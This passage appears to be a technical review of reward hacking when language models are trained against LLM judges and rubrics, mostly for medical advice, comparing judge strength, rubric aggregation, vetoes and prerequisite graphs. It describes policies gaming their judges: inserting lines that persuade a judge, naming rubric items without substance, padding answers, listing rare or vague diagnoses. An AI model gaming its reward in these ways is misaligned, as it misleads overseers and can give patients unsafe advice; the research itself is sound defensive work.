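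All these results depend on a panel of models. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts, using answers from older models. The panel members had a macro-F1 between 79.7 and 80.9, the strong training judge (gpt-oss-120b) had 80.2, and the weak one (GPT-4o-mini) had 76.3. By this measure the strong judge was as good as the panel that checked it, so some of the "exploitation" in its runs may have been the panel's mistakes. The weak judge scored only about four points lower, yet the two training runs turned out very differently, so a small difference in a test before training can matter a great deal.

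Each combination of policy, judge and field also had only one training run, so chance could explain part of the difference. Fan and Yoon found an even worse pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench. With either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the reward rose while a different panel's scores fell. They also had only one run per judge, but their result suggests that a newer small model is not necessarily a strong judge.

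### What makes a judge weak

A judge may be weak because it makes many mistakes on any policy's answers, or because the policy has become more capable than the judge. If only the judge's own accuracy matters, a judge that has worked well for one policy should also work for a larger one, but if the gap in capability matters, a developer may need a more capable judge for each more capable policy.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) argues that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. As a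 remedy, they trained the policy to argue against its own answers in front of the judge.

They also made the judge weaker by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The policy then learned to exploit the judge sooner. This result fits the gap explanation, but it fits the other explanation equally well, because the change also made the judge less accurate.

Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments with larger policies, however, suggest that the capability gap between policy and judge isn't decisive. They repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as judge, using Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters as policies. The exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although the larger policies earned higher scores from the panel. If the gap were decisive, the rate should have risen more for the largest policy. Gao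 and colleagues found a similar result with two policy sizes in 2022. But GPT-4o-mini may have been more capable than all three Qwen models, in which case the runs don't show what happens once a policy becomes more capable than its judge.

#### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two explanations by pairing different policies with different judges. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the task was school mathematics. The judges saw the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer, and replied only yes or no. Wang used eight judges in 12 pairings, with two to four runs each.

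Wang measured a judge's accuracy by its AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. To measure how far training had fooled the judge, Wang used

fooled share = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted before training and F is the share it accepts later. The result is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the judge has come to accept every wrong answer. The table shows half of the pairings. The fooled share is the average over steps 101 to 150.

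| Policy | Judge | Judge's AUC | Correct answers, start to step 150 | Accepted answers, start to step 150 | Fooled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 33% to 2% | 62% to 100% | 0.99 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 33% to 9% | 68% to 100% | 0.98 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 33% to 25% | 57% to 91% | 0.82 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 33% to 33% | 47% to 58% | 0.37 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.81 | 61% to 59% | 69% to 90% | 0.65 |
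| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 61% to 61% | 66% to 78% | 0.41 |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, while accuracy stayed flat or fell. The accepted wrong answers were mostly fluent solutions with a small error. For example, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution that correctly gave the numbers of pictures three children had drawn as 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A medical judge might likewise accept a dose calculation with a wrong last line.

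Wang also trained both policies with the correct answers as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points, so it could have improved with a better signal. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its failure to improve under the judges doesn't show that they were at fault. Its collapse under the weakest judges does show that those judges were at fault, because the policy stayed near 32% when rewarded with the correct answers.

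To compare the two explanations, Wang defined the capability gap as

gap = log (AUC / (1 − AUC)) − log (a / (1 − a))

where a is the policy's accuracy before training. A larger gap means that the judge has a bigger lead. The 0.5B policy with the 3B judge has a gap of 2.40, compared with 1.49 for the 1.5B policy with the 7B judge. If the lead were what protected a judge, the 3B judge should have held out at least as long. Instead, its fooled share reached one half after about 26 steps, and the 7B judge's did so after about 90. A second pair chosen in advance gave the same kind of result, at 19 steps for the larger gap and 37 for the smaller.

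Across all 12 pairings, the fooled share correlated more strongly with the judge's AUC (−0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) than with the gap (−0.30, 95% interval −0.80 to 0.34). This suggests that the judge's accuracy is the better predictor, but the interval for the difference between the two correlations includes zero.

More runs of the same kind might not settle the question. The gap is a measure of the judge's accuracy minus a fixed amount for each policy. With only two policies, the gap and the accuracy mostly rise and fall together, and separating them would take policies with a wider range of abilities. Only one judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than its policy, and it could solve nearly as many of the problems (58.5% compared with 61%). Wang's runs therefore didn't test the case that worries Kenton and colleagues, in which the policy is clearly more capable than its judge.

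#### Size, strictness and accuracy

A judge's size is an unreliable guide to how easily it is fooled. Wang's larger judges were fooled less than smaller ones from the same model family, but judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families ended with fooled shares of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. Among Mahmoud and colleagues' candidates, gpt-oss-20b nearly matched the version six times its size, while the slightly larger Qwen3-30B-A3B made over seven times as many false acceptances.

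Strictness before training can also mislead, because a judge can reject many answers without being good at telling which ones are wrong. The policies in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) learned school maths from their own verdicts on their answers. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model was the strictest judge at first, accepting 44% of wrong answers, compared with 65% for the 4-billion model and 60% for the 14-billion one. After one round of training, it accepted 93% of the policy's wrong answers, the highest rate of the three. The judge and the policy started as the same model, so exploitation doesn't require a gap in capability.

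Wang's result seems to conflict with Lyu and colleagues' finding that accuracy did not predict which patterns a policy would exploit. The results may differ because the studies involved different kinds of mistake. Lyu and colleagues planted patterns, and a single blind spot was enough for the policy to exploit an otherwise accurate judge. In Wang's runs, the policy produced many different wrong solutions, so a judge that was better at checking solutions was harder to fool. Medical training probably involves both kinds of mistake, and a developer would need to measure both accuracy and exposure.

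For now, the evidence supports choosing a judge by its measured errors on the policy's answers rather than by its size or release date. The capability gap between the judge and the policy may still matter, so a developer who moves to a more capable policy should test the judge again.

### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge is harder to exploit when it writes out its reasoning before giving a score. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores on answers to general requests. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. They then trained three small policies against the judges and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

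Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended with a high score from that judge and a poor one from gpt-oss-120b. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the decline. Giving the largest judge a rubric for each request did not prevent the decline, and neither did adding a KL penalty.

The policies trained with reasoning judges looked much better. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, and one small policy outscored several much larger models on a public benchmark graded by GPT-4.1. But when Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of this policy's answers, they found the same trick in all of them. Each answer contained text that led judges to score it highly, but did not do what the user had asked. Instructing gpt-oss-120b to check for the trick didn't help.

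A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training did not predict whether policies trained with that judge would also score highly under gpt-oss-120b. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, and its policies scored highly under both judges. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 86.0, but its policies scored highly only under the judge used in training. The main difference was that the smaller judge had learned by copying gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, while the larger one had learned only from its scores. Copying the reasoning may have given the smaller judge the same weaknesses as gpt-oss-120b, so that answers exploiting them scored highly under both.

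When developers train a medical judge to imitate a stronger model, the stronger model is no longer an independent check, and a high score from it can't show that the advice is good. Someone has to read the answers, and in medicine the readers should include physicians.

Liu and colleagues did find that longer reasoning brought a judge closer to gpt-oss-120b:

| Reasoning effort of the 8B judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Average length of the reasoning, in tokens |
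|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.9 | 43 |
| Medium | 86.0 | 200 |
| High | 89.3 | 982 |

Policies trained with the low-effort judge also declined more severely than those trained with the medium-effort judge. But gpt-oss-120b also graded these policies, so the comparison can't show how much of the benefit was real. Reasoning doesn't always help a judge grade medical answers, since Hisada and colleagues' best judge scored slightly lower with reasoning on. A developer should test a judge with and without reasoning before paying for it.

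### What a costlier judge buys

The compute a judge uses matters because the judge has to read every answer the policy samples. One of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs involved roughly a million answers. A judge that writes 982 tokens of reasoning per answer would produce nearly a billion tokens over that run, compared with 43 million at low effort. Liu and colleagues set aside as many processors for their reasoning judges as for training the policy. The judge alone ran on 32 processors for about 120 hours, or around 3,800 processor-hours per run.

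In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, training with the strong judge raised the HealthBench score by 10.5 points at its best, about a third more than the 7.8 points gained with the weak judge. At step 450 the strong judge's gain was about 60% larger, because the policy trained with the weak judge had lost part of its improvement by then. The stopping point also mattered less with the strong judge, since the policy kept nearly all its gain to the end. A developer who can measure quality independently and stop in time would therefore get less extra benefit from the expensive judge than one who can't.

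gpt-oss-20b may be a cheaper option between the weak and strong judges. In the test before training, it had almost the same false-acceptance rate as gpt-oss-120b. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy with it, so a developer would need a short pilot run to see whether it performs as well during training.

Even the strong judge does not meet the harm table's limits for severe failures, which were between 0.5% and 2%. The panel judged that about 71% of the rubric weight should have failed before training. On that basis, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted about 15% of the criteria that should have failed, and gpt-oss-120b about 7%. Physicians may be harder to satisfy than the panel. In Ren's comparison, which used different questions, gpt-oss-120b accepted 32% of the criteria that physicians agreed were unmet. The stronger judge makes fewer errors, but a developer still has to find out whether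 the remaining ones include failures that could injure someone.

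## Writing the rubric and combining its points

A judge that applies every criterion correctly can still score the worse of two answers higher, because the score also depends on which criteria the rubric contains and how the reward combines them.

### When the worse answer scores higher

Suppose a patient describes the symptoms of a heart attack. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the patient to call emergency services now. It also has twelve easy criteria worth 3 points each, such as explaining what a heart attack is or suggesting a healthier diet. The maximum score is 46. Answer A doesn't tell the patient to call but meets all twelve easy criteria. Answer B tells the patient to call and meets four of the easy ones.

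| Way of combining the points | Answer A (no call) | Answer B (call) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 36/46 = 78% | 22/46 = 48% |
| Three groups that count only when complete | 24/46 = 52% | 22/46 = 48% |
| Weighted sum, with a veto for missing the call | 0% | 48% |

In the second row, the call shares a group with the four easy items that answer B includes, and the other eight items form two groups of four. With this grouping, A still wins, but by 4 percentage points instead of 30. The developer could also make the call worth more. B would win if the call were worth more than 24 points under the weighted sum, or more than 12 with the groups.

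Grouping also changes what the policy gains by improving. If the policy meets each criterion independently of the others, the gain from meeting one of them more often is

(group's points / total points) × probability of meeting all the other criteria in the group

Suppose the policy makes the call in 10% of its answers and meets each easy criterion in 90%. The table shows how many percentage points the average score rises when the policy meets a criterion in another 10% of its answers.

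| Criterion | Weighted sum | Three groups |
|---|---|---|
| The call | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| An easy item in the call's group | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| An easy item in another group | 0.7 | 1.9 |

Grouping weakens the incentive to collect easy points but doesn't remove it. The call becomes more valuable, and the easy items in its group are worth little until the policy learns to make it. But the easy items in the other groups also become more valuable, because those groups are nearly complete.

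### The ProRubric experiment

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, tested a grouping method called ProRubric in medical training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps, with three runs for each way of combining the criteria. All runs used the same questions and training judge.

A different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then gave the policies two scores on HealthBench conversations. Rubric coverage is the usual HealthBench score, which uses the criteria for each conversation and resembles what training rewarded. Appropriateness uses criteria that physicians wrote for the same kind of question and that were held out of the training reward. These criteria are meant to test whether an answer gets the main decision right for the particular person, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

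| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, KL coefficient 0.01 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, KL coefficient 0.04 | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
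| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

When a policy was trained on the weighted sum, its coverage rose but its appropriateness fell to less than half its starting level. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", this policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The first was to convey enough urgency without alarming the parent, and to keep the referral from getting lost in other text. The second was to find out the missing details or give advice for each likely situation. The ProRubric policy's answer was about half as long and met both criteria.

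Grouping the same criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points. Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but barely helped. Reweighting didn't help either, although tripling the weight of the call would have put answer B first in the heart attack example. Only 13.5% of the real criteria were critical, so if all the criteria started with equal weights, the critical ones would hold about 38% of the points after reweighting.

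Under the weighted sum, a KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning. Any remedy can look good if it stops the policy from learning. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which leaves out criteria at random during training, guards against this by also tracking the policy's reward on the full rubric. The KL penalty was more useful with ProRubric. At a coefficient of 0.01, coverage was 30.5 and appropriateness 48.0, so the policy kept nearly half of ProRubric's gain in coverage and had only about a third of its loss in appropriateness.

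Fine-tuning the same model to imitate a public set of answers, each the best of six by rubric score, worked better than any of these rewards. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage was about the same as with ProRubric. Choosing the best of six applies far less optimisation pressure than 300 steps of GRPO, which may be why the rubric did no harm here, though the quality of the collected answers could also explain it. However, imitation lowered the model's score on medical exam questions from 65.2% to 59.5%, while ProRubric left it unchanged.

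All these scores come from a model, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with each other (a balanced F1 of 0.62 compared with 0.65). When a judge from the training judge's family scored the responses instead, the weighted sum seemed to lower appropriateness by only 8.2 points rather than 28.1. A developer who evaluates with such a judge could miss most of the loss.

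### Failure clauses

To prepare ProRubric's groups, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and rewrites every group as a short description. Each description ends with a failure clause, a condition under which the group earns nothing, whatever else the answer contains. One training question came from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria became four groups:

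| Group | Points | The group earns nothing if the answer, for example, |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 | does not recommend urgent evaluation, or does not advise against eating and drinking |
| Possible causes | 118 | gives only harmless explanations, or states a definite diagnosis |
| Expected tests | 36 | leaves out CT scans of both painful areas |
| Clear communication | 20 | uses unexplained jargon, or ends without repeating the safety message |

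A failure clause can penalise something that no criterion mentions, such as delaying urgent care. Removing these clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The clauses can also be too strict. An answer that sends this patient straight to hospital but doesn't mention food and drink loses all 59 points allotted to recognising the emergency.

The training judge gives a single verdict on each group, which makes a group a long compound criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often approve such criteria when an answer meets only some of the parts. A developer could instead ask for a verdict on each criterion and use code to check whether all of them are met, but then the judge's mistakes accumulate. If its mistakes are independent, a judge that recognises each met criterion 95% of the time would accept an answer that meets all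 five criteria in a group only 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time.

### Testing the incentive before training

The researchers also showed how to find out what a reward encourages without training anything. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions, edited each answer in several ways and measured how each edit changed the reward, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
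|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item from the rubric without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Paraphrasing an answer should not change its score, so differences of about one point are probably noise. Under the weighted sum, deleting the key advice or recommending a needless test changes the score by no more than that. An answer that drops its key advice but names one more item from the rubric would gain about 6 points.

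A medical developer can run this test with only a few hundred answers, a model to edit them and the training judge. The developer can take the edits from the harm table, such as deleting an emergency referral or multiplying a dose by ten. If these edits hardly lower the reward, the rubric needs to change before training starts.

### Why ProRubric still ended below the untrained model

Within a group, meeting other criteria can't make up for missing one, but the scores of the groups are still added together. In the car accident example, an answer that fails to recognise the emergency but completes the other three groups earns 174 of 233 points, or 75%, while one that completes only the emergency group earns 25%. The group for possible causes is worth twice as much as the emergency group because each group takes its points from its criteria, and the original rubric gave more points to causes.

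ProRubric also still rewards extra material. Adding relevant content that the user had not asked for raised the reward by 22.7 points under the weighted sum and, judging by the reported ratios, by about 37 points under ProRubric. With the same edit, the share of medical answers that passed a criterion against redundant material fell by 25 percentage points. ProRubric's policy accordingly wrote answers about three times as long as the untrained model's.

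Appropriateness declined more slowly with ProRubric, however. In repeat runs checked every 50 steps, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50 and to 23.8 by step 300. With ProRubric, it was still 50.3 at step 50 and ended at 35.3.

They also tried putting all the criteria into a single group, so no group could be traded off against another. Appropriateness was no better, at 36.9, and coverage was lower. For about two thirds of the questions, all eight sampled answers earned the same reward, so those questions gave GRPO almost no training signal.

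The researchers point out that the untrained model scored well on appropriateness partly by giving cautious answers that met few of the detailed criteria. It is unclear whether ProRubric made the advice better overall. In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric policy to the untrained model in 67% of the pairs with a clear winner, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%. Both judges preferred the untrained model to the policy trained with the weighted sum.

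### Missing criteria or adding up

Researchers disagree about why a correctly applied rubric can make answers worse. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is that rubrics list mostly what to include and little of what to avoid. They classified 12,956 criteria from their training rubrics and found that 90.2% of the weight went to including something and 8.6% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. On HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

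The imbalance is hard to avoid, because a rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it could mislead. In the run with the strong judge, the share of inclusion criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, since they did not test the effect of changing the rubrics.

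*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the problem to adding up the rubric's points. Its best evidence is the run that grouped the same criteria without changing their wording, in which appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.9. The policy trained on a single overall score from 1 to 10 did slightly better still. This is weaker evidence because a judge giving an overall score can account for faults that no criterion mentions, so the gain may not come only from dropping the sum.

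Other results from the same study support the missing-criteria explanation. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person. With the weighted sum otherwise unchanged, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as with grouping. Adding the same criterion to ProRubric raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1. The researchers don't count this criterion as part of their method because it covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. But the results show that a missing criterion can matter about as much as how the points are combined.

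The edits before training point to both causes. The needless test did not lower the score because no criterion forbade it, and deleting the key advice barely lowered it because the rubric gave that advice too few of its many points. Results from other subjects also suggest that adding up points is not enough by itself to cause the decline. Weighted sums lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but raised it by 16.0 in creative and practical writing, where the rubrics had different criteria.

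The evidence therefore suggests that both are causes. Even ProRubric with the added criterion recovered only 17.1 of the 28.1 lost points, so some of the decline remains unexplained.

### Vetoes

A veto deals with the most serious failures separately. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DOCTOR-R1*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to question simulated patients. After each of the model's messages, a judge gives it eight marks between −5 and 5, including marks for safety, reasoning, medical accuracy and empathy. The reward is

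- −1 if the safety mark is below 0
- otherwise −0.75 if the mark for reasoning or accuracy is below 0
- otherwise a weighted average of all eight marks, divided by 5

With the weights used in the study, a message that triggers no veto can't score below about −0.52, even with the worst marks on everything else. A message with a safety failure therefore always ranks below any message without one, however empathetic it is.

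The model trained with the vetoes received a negative safety mark on 0.8% of its responses, compared with 1.8% for a model trained without them. If these rates refer to the study's 500 test cases, that is 4 failures compared with 9, and the difference could be chance. The safety marks also came from the researchers' own judge, whose ranking of models correlated only weakly with that of physicians (0.24, on 40 cases). On HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, the score for emergency referrals was 54.4 with the vetoes and 52.7 without. These results are encouraging but don't establish how much a veto helps.

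A veto also puts more weight on a single verdict. If the judge mistakes "see a doctor if you are worried" for an instruction to call emergency services, answer A from the heart attack example scores 100% with or without a veto. But with a veto, a false rejection removes a good answer's entire reward. Before using a veto, the developer should test the judge on the veto criterion against the limit in the harm table.

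Training can also stall if the policy rarely makes the emergency call. If it makes the call in only 5% of its answers, about two thirds of groups of eight answers will contain no call. All eight answers then receive the same vetoed reward, so they give GRPO no training signal. Training the policy to imitate some good examples before reinforcement learning would make the call more common and reduce this problem.

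The main medical cost is excessive caution. Suppose the policy can't tell whether a patient has an emergency, and an unnecessary emergency call costs 3 points on the rubric for a harmless case. With the weighted sum, missing a necessary call costs 10 points, so recommending the call pays off when the chance of an emergency is above

3 / (3 + 10) = 23%

With a veto, missing the call can cost all 46 points, and the threshold falls to

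3 / (3 + 46) = 6%

If no rubric penalises unnecessary calls, the policy earns more reward by recommending a call to everybody. Physicians have to decide on a reasonable threshold for recommending one. The developer can then raise the penalty for unnecessary calls until the reward matches that threshold, and test the policy on harmless cases as well as emergencies. Lai and colleagues report the rate of safety failures but not of unnecessary referrals, so their result can't show whether the vetoes made the model too cautious.

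### Prerequisite graphs

Sometimes one criterion deserves credit only if the answer also meets another. An answer shouldn't earn points for explaining how to measure out a baby's medicine if the dose is wrong. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* represents such relations as a graph, in which an arrow runs from each prerequisite to the criterion that depends on it. The method, called GEAR, then reduces the credit for the dependent criterion:

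adjusted credit = p × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

Here p is the judge's score for the dependent criterion, from 0 to 1, q is the credit for its prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. GEAR sets λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the criterion applies only under some condition. For example, a penalty for omitting uncertainty makes sense only if the answer gives clinical advice. A criterion with several prerequisites has one such factor for each.

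Suppose the judge gives 0.9 for the measuring instructions but only 0.1 for the correct dose. With a strong prerequisite, the credit for the instructions falls to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25.

The researchers trained two small models three times with each way of combining the points. Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.7 on 500 HealthBench conversations when trained with a weighted sum and 62.9 with GEAR. It scored only 54.6 with a strict version, in which a dependent criterion earned nothing if its prerequisite failed. On a legal benchmark, the scores were 68.4 with the weighted sum, 75.2 with GEAR and 65.0 with the strict version.

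The strict version probably did badly because the judge, Qwen3-8B, wrongly rejected some prerequisites, which also removed valid credit from the criteria that depended on them. In 300 cases that people checked, the strict version preserved 23% of the credit that dependent criteria deserved, compared with 65% for GEAR. A strict rule did beat the weighted sum in the ProRubric study, but there the judge gave one verdict on a whole group, so a mistake about one criterion did not spread through a chain of others.

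Part of GEAR's gain came from making the rubric clearer. When the researchers wrote the prerequisites into the criteria and kept the weighted sum, the average score over three benchmarks and both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2. GEAR reached 73.3 with the original wording. Separate verdicts combined by a rule may work better because they leave the judge less room to approve a compound criterion that an answer only partly meets.

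The method takes little computation. A language model builds the graph once for each question, and the adjustment takes about 4 milliseconds per answer. Checking the links takes more effort. An audit of 180 links found that 8.3% were invalid, but it didn't cover missing links. In medicine, an invalid link could cause a correct warning to lose credit because an unrelated criterion had failed.

GEAR also can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. Its reported gains are mostly in rubric scores, and in the ProRubric study scores of that kind rose while appropriateness fell. In a blind comparison, people preferred answers from GEAR's policies in 72.9% of the pairs with a clear winner, but they were not judging medical correctness.

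### Rubrics updated during training

Some gaps in a rubric become apparent only once the policy starts to exploit them. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds criteria throughout training. For each question, the method pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version of it. Another language model, o3-mini, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria. Removing duplicates leaves about eight new criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum of these and the original ones.

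The method could catch habits such as self-praise. Policies trained on rubrics have learned to write lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which can persuade a judge that the advice is relevant. A fixed rubric is unlikely to mention this, but comparing the answer with an older one that lacks the line reveals it. One of the criteria the method produced was against listing too many details, the fault that the medical policies developed.

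Rezaei and colleagues also derived a limit on the harm from missing criteria. If the true reward is a weighted sum, the error in each training update is at most a constant times the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. One missing criterion about a fatal dose can therefore matter more than many missing criteria about style.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on general requests and science problems, but not on medical advice. On AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, the policy's win rate was 46.4% with fixed human-written rubrics and 55.0% with updated ones. Adding the same general criteria to every question gave 44.4%, so criteria based on the policy's answers seem more useful than universal ones. On the science problems, the rubric score rose only from 39.2 to 41.5.

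*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a reward's mistakes matter most among the highest-scoring answers, because training makes those answers more common. This is a reason to focus on the best answers when writing or updating a rubric. If nearly every good answer to the fever question lists the warning signs, checking for them won't help distinguish the best answers from one another. A more useful criterion might be whether the parent can find the one urgent instruction.

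With eight comparisons per question, the updates would have added about 500,000 model calls to the medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, not counting the removal of duplicates. Physicians couldn't review every new criterion, so a mistaken one could start rewarding bad advice in the middle of a run. Limiting the updates to a few fixed points in training would make medical review practical, though Rezaei and colleagues did not test this.

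The method is also poorly suited to finding omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in *First, do NOHARM*. The prompt requires o3-mini to base every new criterion on one of the two answers rather than its own knowledge. If neither the current policy nor the earlier one tells heart attack patients to call emergency services, no comparison will produce a criterion for that advice.

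## Adding evidence, extra judges or an opposing model

A judge without the right diagnosis can't detect that a confident answer is wrong, however good the rubric is. A developer can add evidence, extra judges or an opposing model, but each catches only some errors, and training tends to produce answers with errors it misses.

| Addition | Errors it can catch | What the policy may learn instead |
|---|---|---|
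| Reference answer | a wrong conclusion | answers vague enough to match anything |
| Retrieved evidence | claims without support | saying very little |
| Fixed rule | one known trick | a different trick |
| Several judges | mistakes that only one judge makes | mistakes that all the judges accept |
| Opposing model | faults that a critic can point out | false but persuasive criticism |

### Reference answers and near misses

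If the correct diagnosis is already known, the judge only has to compare the policy's answer with it, which is easier than diagnosing the case. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with this kind of judge on 959 pathology cases. The policy reads the patient's history and a description of the tissue, lists up to ten possible diagnoses and requests tests. In a second round, it receives test results and names a final diagnosis. The judge, Qwen2.5-32B, has the confirmed diagnosis and records where it appears in the policy's list.

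The policy learned two ways to earn credit without diagnosing better. It added rare diseases to its diagnoses in every case, and one of them would occasionally be right. It also gave vague diagnoses such as "vascular tumour", which covers Kaposi sarcoma and many other diseases, and the judge tended to accept these as a match.

Hua and colleagues made long lists less profitable by basing the reward on the position i of the right diagnosis in a list of n:

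reward = e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ))

The first round used τ = 0.8, which gives the right diagnosis a reward of 1 if it is the only one listed, 0.71 if it is first in a list of ten, and 0.20 if it is second. When any list containing the right diagnosis earned a reward of 1, the policy listed 9.6 diseases on average. The ranked reward, with a higher τ in the second round, reduced the average to 7.4, and the lists contained the right diagnosis at least as often.

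They also gave the judge near misses to help it catch vague diagnoses. These are diseases the original case report considered but that turned out to be wrong. For Kaposi sarcoma, they might be angiosarcoma and haemangioma. "Vascular tumour" fits both as well as the right answer, so it is too vague to count. If any entry is too vague, contradicts the confirmed diagnosis or names a disease that doesn't exist, the whole list gets no credit and loses another 0.3 points.

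The trained model's list contained the right diagnosis in 64.8% of test cases, compared with 49.6% for a model of the same size that had learned by imitating worked cases. The trained model's final diagnosis was right in 38.2% of cases, compared with 30.1% for the imitation model. Hua and colleagues did not train a model without the penalty, so its contribution is unknown. Only 384 of the training cases came with near misses, so the judge had nothing to test vagueness against in the other 60%.

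The trained model also still listed vague diagnoses. For a woman whose eyelid tumour was Kaposi sarcoma, it listed ten possibilities, eight of which were kinds of metastatic tumour, including "metastatic tumor" itself and "metastatic lipoma", although lipomas are benign. Kaposi sarcoma was not on the list. The model reached the right diagnosis only after it received test results that identified the virus that causes Kaposi sarcoma. It had asked only for general laboratory methods, not for a test for that virus. The program that fills in missing results has access to the confirmed diagnosis, so it may have revealed the answer.

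A reference answer doesn't make up for a weak judge either. Hua and colleagues tried a 7-billion-parameter judge to save computing time, but it miscounted positions and made wrong comparisons. If the reference reply to the fever question leaves out a warning sign, a judge that relies on that reply has no basis for requiring the sign.

A well-informed judge is also unlikely to pass on much of its knowledge to the model it trains. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Judges that knew the answers improved the models' replies to new questions by only about one in a hundred. The training rewarded answers the models could already produce, so it mainly taught them when to trust those answers.

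### Checking claims against retrieved evidence

Instead of comparing the whole answer with a reference, a checker can test whether each claim follows from the medical literature. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to search medical articles and textbooks before answering. The checker splits the answer into claims and compares each one with the retrieved passages. A supported claim scores 1, a neutral one 0 and a contradicted one −1.5, each multiplied by the checker's confidence. The average over all claims is the check score, and

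reward = match with a reference answer × (1 + check score) − format penalty

An answer whose claims all have full support therefore earns double. But because the check score is an average, every additional claim could lower it. If the checker is fully confident, an answer with one supported claim has a check score of 1, while an answer with five supported claims and one neutral claim has a score of 0.83, even if the neutral claim is the warning the patient most needs.

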